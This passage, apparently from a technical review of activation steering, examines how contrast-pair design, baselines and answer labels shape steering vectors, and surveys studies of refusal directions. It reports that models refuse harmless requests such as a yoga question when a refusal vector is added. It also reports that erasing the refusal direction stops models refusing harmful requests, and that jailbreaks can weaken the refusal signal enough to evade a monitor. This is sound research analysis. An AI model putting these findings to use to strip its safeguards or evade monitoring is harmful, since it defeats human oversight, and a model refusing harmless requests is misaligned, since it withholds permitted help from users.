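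On 500 questions such as whether "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", the vector cut Llama's accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and every wrong answer afterwards was "contradiction". A vector built with PCA instead of the difference of means had a similar effect, cutting accuracy to 44.2%. Renaming the labels doesn't help if the right and wrong answers still end on different tokens. When Yuan and Vlachos changed the labels to "Yes" and "No", or to "A" and "B", the model still missed every contradiction and the difference vectors still followed the labels.

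The collapse alone doesn't show whether the vector represents a label or a concept. If it represented "these statements contradict each other", adding it on every question should also make the model treat the statements in every question as contradictory. Another test, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before the label, separates the two possibilities better. Adding the vector only at the label had the full effect, while adding it only during the reasoning had none. If the vector improved the reasoning, adding it there should have had some effect.

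The vector's strength is a weak point in their case. They write that no strength fixed the contradictions without damaging the other answers, but accuracy in their sweep was perfect on both the original questions and another benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1. The collapse to 40.4% came at a strength of 1.5, so a weaker vector might have done less harm.

### Moving the letters

A cleaner way to separate the label from the concept is to keep the vector fixed and change what the labels mean. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with NormBank, a dataset about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The prompts listed A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected, and ended with "Answer:". The researchers read the activation there, before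 the model wrote its answer letter, and computed the difference of means in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Suppose a vector built this way points from taboo towards expected. The researchers then changed the key so that A meant expected, B meant taboo and C meant normal. The vector should now favour A if it contains the concept, but still favour C if it contains the old answer letter.

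The vector mostly favoured the old letter. Under the original key, it raised the score of the target answer relative to its opposite by 4.63, in units of log-likelihood. Under the five other keys, its effect on the old letters averaged about 3.4, while its effect on the intended meanings averaged about 0.3. The effect on the old letters was larger under all five. The vector probably carried some of the concept too. If it only favoured letters by fixed amounts, its effect on the meanings would cancel over all six keys, so the average over the other five would be about −0.9 instead of 0.3.

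The last token of these prompts was the same on both sides of every pair, as with Vicidomini's full stop. This keeps the word just read from contributing to the difference between activations, but that difference can still reflect the word the model is about to write. When Gao and colleagues read the activation at the end of the scenario, before the question and the list of options, the old-letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 (now measured as a difference in probability). Reading there almost entirely removes the letter's effect, but it doesn't prove that the remaining difference represents the concept.

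Depth also mattered. Halfway through the models, the vectors followed the meanings slightly more than the old letters, but three quarters of the way through, they clearly followed the letters more. This fits with the other studies. Yuan and Vlachos steered Llama at layer 13 of 16, where the next word is presumably almost determined, while Tan and colleagues used layer 13 of 32, where the letter was less likely to dominate.

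Qwen2.5-7B was an exception in a larger set of tests that also varied the order of the options and used other symbols. It followed the meanings more than the letters. Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that asks whether an action is bad, ok or good, was another exception, as all five new keys favoured the meanings on average. But the researchers used layers about halfway through three of the four models for that dataset, so the depth may explain the result as well as the data do.

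The letter dominated these vectors' effect but not their geometry. Gao and colleagues found the few directions to which the choice between letters was most sensitive. These held 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the old-letter effect, while the other 84.6% produced 1.0%. So the reading position can mislead in two ways. It can inflate the variance share with a token, as in the template example, or it can leave a small token component that produces nearly all of the effect, which is then wrongly attributed to the rest of the vector.

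This can make multiple-choice tests a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. The researchers compared multiple-choice and free-text tests of published steering vectors for two Llama 2 chat models. The refusal vector changed the scores of the answer letters a lot but did not clearly change how often the models refused in free text. The sycophancy vector made free-text answers more sycophantic without raising the multiple-choice score for sycophancy.

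### Comparing the remedies

Ending both texts with the same token is the simplest remedy, and it is easy to check at the embedding layer whether it has worked. It is enough when the two texts would continue in much the same way, as most sentences do after a full stop, but not when the next token is the answer. What comes before the shared token also matters. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that reading at a fixed position often picked up padding or end-of-text tokens, so they read at the closing bracket after the answer letter. The bracket is the same for every answer, but attention can easily copy the letter from the position just before it.

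Reading several positions is more informative than reading one because the three parts of the difference vary differently across positions. The word just read affects its own position most, and the upcoming answer should matter most just before the model writes it. A concept that the model carries through the text should appear at more than one position. If the first components agree at the end of the scenario, at a neutral token and just before the answer, a single token is unlikely to explain them. If they disagree, as the directions for harm and refusal did, the researcher should report them separately. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) treats the source text and reading position as a separate choice that can change the resulting vector, whether it is computed by averaging or by PCA.

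Averaging over tokens weakens anything that happens at only one of them. In a 20-token text, a word that adds 4 units at its own position adds 0.2 to the average, so its squared length falls from 16 to 0.04. A concept present at every token keeps its full length, but one that the model represents at only one token shrinks as much as the unwanted word. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) averages over whole responses that a model wrote under aligned and malicious instructions. Averaging also raises the variance share by cancelling scatter and, as described earlier, can bring back outliers at the first token. The study plots the averaged activations beside the individual ones, because steering acts on the latter.

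Another option is to match tokens before subtracting. For each activation from the positive texts, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) finds the most similar activation from the negative texts, by cosine similarity, and subtracts it. The two will often come from the same or similar words, so the subtraction should remove most of the word's effect and leave the effect of the context. But this matching also tends to select pairs that differ little in the concept, so some of the concept may cancel too.

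Changing the answer format tests the label's role directly. When Gao and colleagues replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z, or with numbers, the old-letter effect shrank in all four models. In Mistral-7B it fell from about 4.7 to 1.0 with the other letters and 0.3 with numbers. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours using seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but all seven types worked on average and none was clearly best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's longer thesis, adds that the prompt types tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Each vector may mix a shared concept with a part specific to its format, though several different directions could also produce the same behaviour.

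If the first reading is right, pooling formats should bring the first component closer to the concept while lowering the share of variance it explains. Suppose the concept has length 1 and each format adds its own vector of length 2, perpendicular to the concept and to the other formats' vectors. With one format, every difference is the same, so the first component explains 100% of the variance, but its cosine with the concept is only 0.45. Pooling four formats equally raises the cosine to 0.71 and lowers the share to 40%. With sixteen formats, the cosine is 0.89 and the share is 25%.

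## Can the choice of pairs hide dimensions that exist?

Confounds, outliers and stray tokens add things to the difference vectors that don't belong to the concept. Pairs can also leave out part of the concept. If some factor never changes in the dataset, no analysis of the differences can recover how the model represents it.

### A factor that never varies

Suppose a model stores the size of a box as two numbers, its height along a direction $a$ and its width along a perpendicular direction $b$. Going from short to tall, or from narrow to wide, moves an activation by 2 units. A researcher could write four pairs that differ in size:

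| Pair | Height | Width | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| tall narrow box, short narrow box | varies | narrow | $2a$ |
| tall wide box, short wide box | varies | wide | $2a$ |
| wide tall box, narrow tall box | tall | varies | $2b$ |
| wide short box, narrow short box | short | varies | $2b$ |

With only the first two pairs, the uncentred share is 100% and size looks one-dimensional. With all four, the share is 50%. Centring would bring it back to 100%, as it does whenever the differences take only two distinct values. If 95 pairs out of 100 vary the height and 5 vary the width, the uncentred share is 95%, which is the proportion of height pairs the researcher happened to write.

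The missing factor can also be something that both texts in a pair share, such as the setting. As shown earlier, the difference for a pair is $2B(x)$, where $x$ is the shared content and $B(x)$ is half the effect of the edit in that content. If $x$ hardly changes from pair to pair, $B(x)$ probably hardly changes either, so the differences are nearly identical even if the edit would have very different effects in other contexts.

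The template pairs in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* are narrow in this way. Each emotion sentence states outright that someone is happy or sad, and nobody hides a feeling, remembers one or feels two at once. These pairs are fine for computing a steering vector, which is what the researchers wanted, but a high variance share from them would be little evidence about how the model represents emotion in a story.

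Recordings of brain activity also reveal more dimensions when they cover a wider variety of tasks. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* counts the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance in recordings from two monkeys. Within a single task, the count was about 2 to 4 in all three regions studied. With all the tasks pooled, it rose to about 8 in the dorsal premotor cortex, but only to about 5 in the primary motor and somatosensory cortex.

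*Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats* reports several times as many dimensions in motor cortex as earlier studies found in constrained tasks. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* describes a theoretical argument that the complexity of the task puts an upper limit on the number of dimensions an experimenter can observe.

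A low dimension count can still be correct. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* examined artificial networks trained on simple cognitive tasks and found that their activity had only two or three dimensions. These networks mainly had to represent the angle of their response and had learned little else, so the simple tasks gave a fair picture of them. A language model has learned far more than any one template can reveal.

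### Fifty-five kinds of harm and one baseline

Even a varied dataset can look simple if every comparison uses the same baseline. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful content, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. Each probe learned to distinguish ten prompts of one kind from the same ten harmless prompts, which came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

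Each probe has a weight vector, which is the direction it uses to detect harm. Shah and colleagues ran SVD on the 55 weight vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first component accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length in every layer except the second-to-last. They concluded that the space of harmful concepts is close to a single line.

The shared baseline could explain much of this. Let $\mu_k$ be the average activation for harm of kind $k$, $\mu_0$ the average for the harmless prompts, and $\bar\mu$ the average of all the $\mu_k$. Then

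$$\mu_k - \mu_0 = (\bar\mu - \mu_0) + (\mu_k - \bar\mu).$$

The first bracket is the same for all 55 kinds of harm, so only the second distinguishes scams from weapons. The first contains whatever the kinds have in common, plus any other difference between the harmful dataset and those ten Alpaca prompts, such as length or phrasing. A probe's weights aren't exactly a difference of means, but training a simple linear probe initially moves its weights in roughly that direction, so they probably contain a similar common part.

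Chance alone can produce a large common part. Suppose all 56 sets of ten prompts came from the same source, so that their averages differed only by sampling error. The baseline's error would appear in all 55 differences. If the errors are similar in length and nearly perpendicular, as independent errors spread over thousands of dimensions would be, any two differences have a cosine of about 0.5. For $K$ comparisons with one baseline, the first component then holds

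$$\frac{K+1}{2K}$$

of the squared length, which is 51% for $K = 55$. With a separate baseline for each kind, it would hold only about 2%.

Shah and colleagues did not test this interpretation, but some of their other results fit it. They listed the ten words that most strongly triggered certain probes. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine of their ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". They also clustered the weight vectors, and the clusters matched broader categories of harm no better than chance. We would expect both results if the common part dominates and the rest is mostly noise.

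But the probes would also share a large component if the model strongly represented harm in general. Subtracting the average of the 55 weight vectors and running SVD again would show how much structure remains among the kinds of harm. Matched baselines would be better, such as comparing questions about tax evasion with questions about legal tax planning.

Shah and colleagues ran another test that points towards more dimensions. They deleted each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87% in Llama, and stayed at about 89% in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. At face value, a good deal of information about harm lies outside the original directions. The new probes' weight vectors in Llama also lay fairly close to a line, with at least 84% of their squared length along one component in every layer. However, the new probes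 used the same ten harmless prompts, so their weight vectors could have a common part for the same reason.

Ten prompts per class are too few for this test to be conclusive. The probes use every token, but ten short prompts probably contain only a few hundred tokens, while each activation has 4,096 numbers. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate its training data perfectly, whether or not one direction is missing. Accuracy on held-out data is more informative, but a random split by token would put tokens from the same prompt in both the training and test sets, and a split by prompt would leave only about two prompts for testing. When Shah and colleagues tested the probes on harmful requests and maths problems from other datasets, average accuracy was only 65%.

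A noisy probe also makes deletion incomplete. If harm had only one direction and the probe's direction had a cosine of 0.7 with it, deleting the probe's direction would leave about half of the true direction's squared length. A new probe could use that remainder and do nearly as well. The retrained probes may therefore overstate harm's complexity, even if the 95% figure understates it.

### One behaviour, seven templates

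In their study of seven prompt types, Braun and colleagues changed only the template and kept the model, behaviours and questions the same. This shows how much of the geometry comes from the wording around a question. The templates used different combinations of a prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples.

Vectors from different templates for the same behaviour had average cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain such low values, because vectors from the same template had cosines above 0.99 once they used 200 or more pairs. Someone using only one template would have had a stable vector and no sign that other templates gave different directions.

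Braun and colleagues also measured agreement, the cosine between each difference vector and the average difference. Agreement is closely related to the variance share: when every difference has length one, the average squared cosine is the share that lies along the average difference. Using the template with only a filled-in answer, they compared 36 datasets on Llama-2-7B-chat. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

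This counts in favour of the variance share, since differences that point the same way do seem to indicate a behaviour that one vector can control when the template stays the same. But those differences need not lie close to a line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the thesis that extends this work, compares the lengths of the individual differences with the length of their average vector. In the datasets where steering worked best, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector, so the average vector accounted for about a quarter of the squared length. In the datasets where it worked worst, a typical difference was more than four times as long, so the average vector accounted for less than about 6%.

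Agreement among the differences becomes misleading when the template changes within each pair. For each behaviour, the thesis writes one instruction that encourages it and another that discourages it, and puts them before every question. For interest in music, one instruction tells the model to answer as someone who deeply appreciates music, and the other as someone who finds it unimportant. Every pair therefore swaps the same two instructions, and when no answer is filled in, both prompts end with the same question. By the argument above, the differences should be nearly identical across pairs.

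The thesis measured how consistently the vectors pointed in the same direction for each template. For a behaviour that ranked 34th out of 36 for ease of steering, the average cosine was 0.19 with only the answer filled in and 0.99 with only an instruction. But, as in the earlier comparison of formats, no template was clearly best, and all seven tended to fail on the same behaviours. If higher agreement predicted easier steering across templates as it does across datasets, the instruction-only template should have made this behaviour one of the easiest to steer.

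The comparison may be slightly unfair to the instruction vectors, because the thesis tested all the vectors on questions in the same format, which may favour vectors built from similar prompts. It also covers only one model and only multiple-choice questions. Still, a change from 0.19 to 0.99 with the same model and behaviour is hard to explain except by the template.

The thesis concludes that the templates give different linear approximations of one nonlinear representation, and that better training data can't fix unreliable steering. The first conclusion is plausible, but the evidence doesn't fully support the second. All seven templates used the same sets of questions, so the experiment didn't test whether a wider range of situations would help.

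### Different vectors with similar effects

One might hope to find out whether a narrow set of pairs had missed something by checking whether its vector steers the model properly. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this can't work, because many different vectors have the same effect. For small steering strengths $\alpha$, adding a vector $v$ changes the scores of the next tokens approximately as follows:

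$$o(x, \alpha) \approx o_0(x) + \alpha J(x)\,v,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $o_0(x)$ the scores without steering, and $J(x)$ a matrix that gives the scores' sensitivity to each direction. If $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect to this approximation. There are then infinitely many vectors that behaviour can't tell apart.

The weak point is that $J$ depends on the prompt. A direction that does nothing in one context may matter in another, and $v_0$ is undetectable only if it has no effect on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurement doesn't establish how many directions meet that condition. They estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy from 200 prompts, which can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the unoccupied directions are the ones the output is insensitive to.

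They also steered a Llama and a Qwen model on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, and scored the text with classifiers. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector usually made little difference to the scores. In another test, they compared steering with the difference of means to steering with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the average scores they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations for every trait.

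Outputs can still differ when classifier scores are similar. Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured how far the next-token scores moved. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector moved them 85% to 105% as far as the original steering had. In Llama, the range was 54% to 84%. The extra vector clearly changed the models' outputs, even though the classifier scores mostly stayed the same. The vectors with a cosine of −0.54, which were for sentiment in Llama, point in largely opposite directions, so their similar scores may just mean that neither had much effect on sentiment.

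The experiments therefore support only the claim that a coarse behavioural test can't single out one direction, which is weaker than the theory's claim. That still undermines the test as a check, because a vector from narrow pairs can pass it while missing part of the concept, especially if the test prompts are as narrow as the training pairs. In the box example, a vector along $a$ would pass every test about height.

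### Splitting one contrast set

If a set of pairs contains several kinds of difference, one can try to separate them instead of averaging them. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* trains a small sparse autoencoder directly on the difference vectors, and the autoencoder rebuilds each vector from about 4 of 16 learned directions. The researchers steered a model along each direction, had language models describe the effect, and kept the directions that were relevant, matched their descriptions, and did not duplicate one another.

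They applied this to unsafe and safe responses, and to biomedical texts with Alpaca as the comparison. Between 2 and 7 directions remained, depending on the dataset, model and layer. The unsafe set gave separate directions for explosives, hacking and emotional manipulation, among others, and the biomedical set gave directions for cell signalling, diseases, treatments and research findings.

An average difference can mostly reflect one topic even when the dataset covers several. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the average difference between unsafe and safe responses mostly produced talk of cyberattacks, although the data also covered explosives and human trafficking. Someone who checked only whether that vector had a consistent effect would have considered it a success.

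The number of surviving directions doesn't measure how many dimensions the concept has. The researchers chose to start with 16 directions, and a larger autoencoder gave more and finer ones. They acknowledge that the decomposition isn't unique and that they had no human labels to check the descriptions against. When they replaced the autoencoder with SVD, the surviving directions had effects about as consistent as before but often represented different things. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the only SVD direction that survived for the unsafe set represented the use of the word "online", whereas the autoencoder had found directions for disruption, manipulation, hacking and explosives.

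Some of the directions also seem to reflect vocabulary more than concepts. One biomedical direction mostly made the model use the word "patients". The broad comparison between medical texts and general instructions captured several aspects of medicine, along with typical medical wording.

### Tight pairs and broad pairs

Contrast pairs that differ in one word of a fixed template remove most confounds but cover only a narrow version of the concept. Broader pairs, such as unsafe and safe responses to unrelated requests, cover more of the concept but also differ in topic and style. The share of variance explained may therefore be high for the template pairs because they are narrow, and low for the broader pairs because of confounds.

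A researcher can get some of the benefits of both by matching closely within each pair while varying the content widely from pair to pair. Suppose a concept takes four equally common forms, each with its own perpendicular direction, and a pair shows one form with a squared length of 1. Suppose also that unmatched topics add a squared length of 4 along another direction, with a sign that varies from pair to pair:

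| Design | First component | Uncentred share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs, one form | that form | 100% |
| Unmatched pairs, all four forms | topic | 80% |
| Matched pairs, all four forms | any of the four forms | 25% |

Only the last design shows that the concept has four directions. The two misleading designs give much higher shares, so choosing pairs for a high share would favour those designs.

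The last design can still mislead if each form has its own template. The four directions might then reflect the templates rather than the forms, as with the answer formats in the previous section. A crossed design, which uses every template with every form, can separate the effects of template and form. The same issue arises when researchers mix several kinds of facts to study truth, or vary the tone of a review as well as its verdict.

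It also isn't always clear which forms belong to the concept. Shah and colleagues labelled one of the 55 kinds of harm in their study "tax planning". If its direction differs from the one for weapons, harm could have several dimensions, or tax planning might not belong on the list. Comparing the directions can't show which explanation is right, so a researcher needs to define harm before counting its dimensions.

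## Is refusal one direction?

Chat models refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Refusal is probably the best-known example of a behaviour that one direction seems to control, although the original evidence didn't involve variance explained. Later researchers have used variance to study refusal, and have also found other directions that affect it.

### Erasing and adding a direction

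Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones from a different dataset, at many layers and token positions. They kept the vector that had the strongest effect on refusal without disturbing other behaviour much. Erasing that vector's direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

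Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Interventions like these give more direct evidence about behaviour than a share of variance does. In OLMo-3, as described earlier, the refusal direction had a strong effect even though activations hardly vary along it. But the experiment could not show how many refusal directions there are, because a difference of means always gives just one.

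Suppose a model refuses whenever two perpendicular signals, $a$ and $b$, add up to more than 4. A typical harmful request has 3 units of each, and a harmless one has none. Erasing $a$ leaves a total of 3, so the model answers the harmful request. Adding 5 units of $a$ to a harmless request makes the model refuse it. By these tests, $a$ is necessary and sufficient for refusal, and so is $b$. The difference of means points halfway between them, so erasing it removes both signals. A single direction can therefore be enough to change the behaviour even when other directions also contribute to it.

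### A second component after adversarial training

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, used variance to ask whether a different kind of training changes how a model represents refusal. In adversarial training, a model learns to behave well despite disturbances that someone has chosen to make it fail. The latent version disturbs the activations at an inner layer, and an older version disturbs the token embeddings. Abbas and colleagues applied each to Llama 2 7B chat, then ran SVD on the differences between 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions in all three models:

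| Model | First component | Second component | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 2.0 |
| Embedding version | 43.8% | 4.8% | 2.3 |
| Latent version | about 54% | about 20% | 1.9 |

Abbas and colleagues expected the disturbances to disperse the representation of refusal. Instead, the variance explained by the two leading components together rose from 54% to about 74%, and they concluded that latent training makes refusal easier to approximate with a single vector. It does so only slightly, since one vector leaves about 46% of the variance unexplained in the latent version and 51% in the original. Most of the increase came from the second component, which rose from about 5% to about 20% of the variance. Abbas and colleagues also describe the result as a two-dimensional encoding.

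The second component might not be part of refusal. Because the pairs were unmatched, it could be a confound, such as topic or length, that the extra training made more prominent. One pair, for example, contrasted a request about exploiting software flaws with a request for tips on staying healthy. Adding the second component on its own and checking whether the model refuses would help settle this, but the intervention experiments used only the difference of means.

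Those experiments give limited support to the idea of a cleaner representation. The vector from the latent version had the largest effect in all three models. But when each model received its own vector, the confidence intervals for the latent version and the original overlapped. Although the differences were more concentrated after latent training, plots of the leading components suggested that the training made harmful and harmless prompts less separable.

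### Harmfulness and refusal

A more basic problem with comparing harmful and harmless prompts is that models usually refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones. Suppose harmfulness adds a vector $a$ to the activation, and the decision to refuse adds a perpendicular vector $b$ of the same length. If the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, each difference is $a + b$. The first component's uncentred share is then 100%, and its cosine with both $a$ and $b$ is 0.71.

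To separate harmfulness from refusal, a researcher needs harmless prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. Refused harmless prompts minus answered harmless prompts gives $b$, and answered harmful prompts minus answered harmless prompts gives $a$. With equal numbers of these two contrasts, the share of variance explained falls to 50%.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such prompts and read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. Harmful prompts that the model went on to answer lay closer to other harmful prompts at the first position and closer to other answered prompts at the second. The activations therefore seem to group first by harmfulness and then, a few tokens later, by whether the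 model will refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second was only about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness vector or the refusal vector can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusal alone can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, allowing only the answers "Certainly" and "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness vector generally changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector left it at "No".

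The unchanged "No" is weak evidence by itself, because a vector that makes refusing words more likely would make "No" more likely anyway. The test with harmful requests is stronger evidence. The model initially answered "Certainly", meaning that the request was harmful, and adding the refusal vector changed its answer to "No". A vector that made requests seem more harmful should have pushed it towards "Certainly" instead.

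A reader discussing the forum summary *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. Its authors accepted that the vector may work at a shallow level, by producing words that mean refusal. This possibility fits Labunets's finding that repeated openings such as "I'm sorry" make refusal look simpler. It also affects how to read the original claim, because Arditi and colleagues took their vectors from the formatting tokens after the instruction and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase.

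Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) weakened the refusal signal, but their activations still grouped with those of harmful prompts. A monitor that read only the refusal direction could miss such requests.

Representing harmfulness may take several directions. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a forum report on another model, found that the directions for different kinds of harm stayed related during training but did not converge to one.

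### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, for example because they lack the necessary information, can't process an audio file, or have no body to do what the user asks. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as human. For each category, they took the difference of means between 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 ordinary prompts.

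In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. They ranged from −0.06, between incomplete questions and a set of prompts for testing excessive caution, to 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. Directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95, so sampling error can't explain the differences. The safety categories formed one cluster, and requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities formed another.

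SVD on the 11 directions, each scaled to length one, would put about 61% of the squared length in the first component and give a participation ratio of about 2.4. Ten of the 11 categories shared a pool of ordinary prompts, so part of that component could come from the shared baseline, as with the 55 kinds of harm in the previous section.

Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 vectors made the models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. However, the effects look most alike at high strengths, where refusal rates are near their maximum and have little room to differ. At the highest strength in Gemma, every vector made the model refuse roughly 90% or more of the harmless prompts. At a moderate strength, the figure ranged from 47% for the incomplete-question vector to 100% for several of the safety vectors.

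The vectors also produced different kinds of refusal. In Gemma, the vector from questions that treat the model as human led to refusals that all cited the model's own limitations, even when the request was harmful. The vector from incomplete questions mostly made the model say it didn't understand, and the vector from inappropriate topics made it object on grounds of safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where nearly half of the refusals from the first vector cited safety instead.

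When Joad and colleagues erased a direction derived from safety refusals, the models still declined many requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. The safety direction is therefore not necessary for every kind of refusal, which adding directions had not shown.

Their data also allow a check on the separation of harmfulness and refusal. They compared several contrasts in Gemma at the token just before the reply:

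| Contrast | Compared with | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | Refused harmful minus answered harmless | 0.10 |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless | Refused harmful minus answered harmful | 0.47 |
| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | Refused harmful minus answered harmful | 0.28 |

The last row compares two estimates of refusal with harmfulness held fixed. In the simple model above, both would equal $b$ and their cosine would be 1. The actual cosine is 0.28, which suggests that Gemma's refusals of harmless and harmful prompts differ in more than harmfulness. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations cluster by behaviour near the reply. However, the two results come from different models, and harmless prompts that a model refuses are rare and probably unusual in other ways.

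### A leading component from any three vectors

Researchers sometimes extract the first component of several partly similar directions and treat it as the concept they share. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* for abstention, where a model declines because it can't answer reliably. They computed separate directions from questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises. They then scaled each direction to length one and ran SVD. The first component held 55% to 67% of the total squared length in three models.

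They warned that SVD returns a leading component even when its inputs are only weakly related, so the share doesn't establish a common mechanism. If $K$ vectors have length one and every pair has the same cosine $c$, with $c$ at least zero, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,c}{K}.$$

The first component would explain 33% of the variance even if the three vectors were perpendicular. A share of 55% corresponds to a pairwise cosine of about 0.33, and 67% to about 0.5. The actual cosines ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, so the share here mostly measures how similar the three directions were on average.

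The number of vectors also matters when comparing studies. For the 11 kinds of refusal, 61% of the variance corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.57, but for three vectors it would correspond to only 0.42. "More than half of the variance" is therefore stronger evidence of a common part with 11 vectors than with three.

Lim and colleagues therefore relied mainly on behavioural evidence. Adding the shared vector made the models abstain on 78% to 100% of the answerable questions from the three sources, and on 88% to 93% of trivia questions from a fourth source that was not used to find the vector. A random vector of the same length had little effect, although they tried only one per model. The shared vector also made models withhold answers in open-ended conversation, so it may represent a general reluctance to answer rather than a judgement that a question is unanswerable.

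The cosine between the abstention and refusal directions ranged from 0.25 to 0.68. The two vectors produced different explanations. With the abstention vector, 87% to 96% of valid responses cited things like missing information or a false premise. With the refusal vector, at least 96% cited safety. (The researchers caution that their refusal direction may also contain differences in topic.)

Yet subtracting the abstention vector, which they had computed only from harmless questions, weakened refusal of harmful requests in every model. Removing the part of the vector along the refusal direction made this effect smaller in two models, but not noticeably so in Llama 3.1 8B. Two directions can therefore differ in angle and in the explanations they produce and still influence the same behaviour. The cosine between them didn't predict how strong that influence would be.

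### Mistaken refusals

Models sometimes refuse a harmless task, such as translating a sentence about violence, because the text sounds dangerous. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), Maskey, Dras and Naseem compared these mistaken refusals with correct ones in Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they counted the principal components needed to cover 80% of the variance in the activations. Mistaken refusals needed more components, especially in the middle layers, which the researchers took as evidence that these refusals occupy a higher-dimensional subspace.

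Sample size doesn't explain the result, because the original dataset had fewer mistaken refusals (48) than correct ones (75), and a smaller sample tends to give a lower component count. But the count describes variation in the activations, not in the difference that refusal makes to them. If refusal shifted every prompt's activations by the same vector, the centred variance would come entirely from other differences between the prompts. Maskey and colleagues found that activations in the middle layers cluster mainly by task, with mistaken refusals lying inside the cluster for their task. The extra components may therefore reflect differences between the tasks and texts.

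Their comparison of directions is more relevant. They computed refusal directions for separate tasks and measured how much of each set one best direction could capture:

| Model | Mistaken refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The gap is large only in Llama, and Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that this half of their argument is weaker for the other models. Noise could account for part of the gap, because the average differences for mistaken refusals were short. Sampling error of about the same size would rotate a short vector more than a long one, lowering the similarity between tasks.

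Erasing the general refusal direction in Llama reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones, while a method that took the task into account reduced mistaken refusals more. This suggests that the representation of refusal depends partly on the task. Maskey and colleagues distinguish causal linearity, where changing one direction changes the behaviour, from representational linearity, where one direction summarizes the data well. They argue that correct refusals have both properties in Llama. But a share of 79.7% still leaves about a fifth of the squared length in other directions, and it describes task averages, not individual prompts.

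### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by their effects instead of computing them from averages. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal more likely, and erasing it had to reduce refusal of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones. They then searched for regions in which every direction met these conditions.

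The regions they found are cones. Given perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length one, the cone is the set of all combinations

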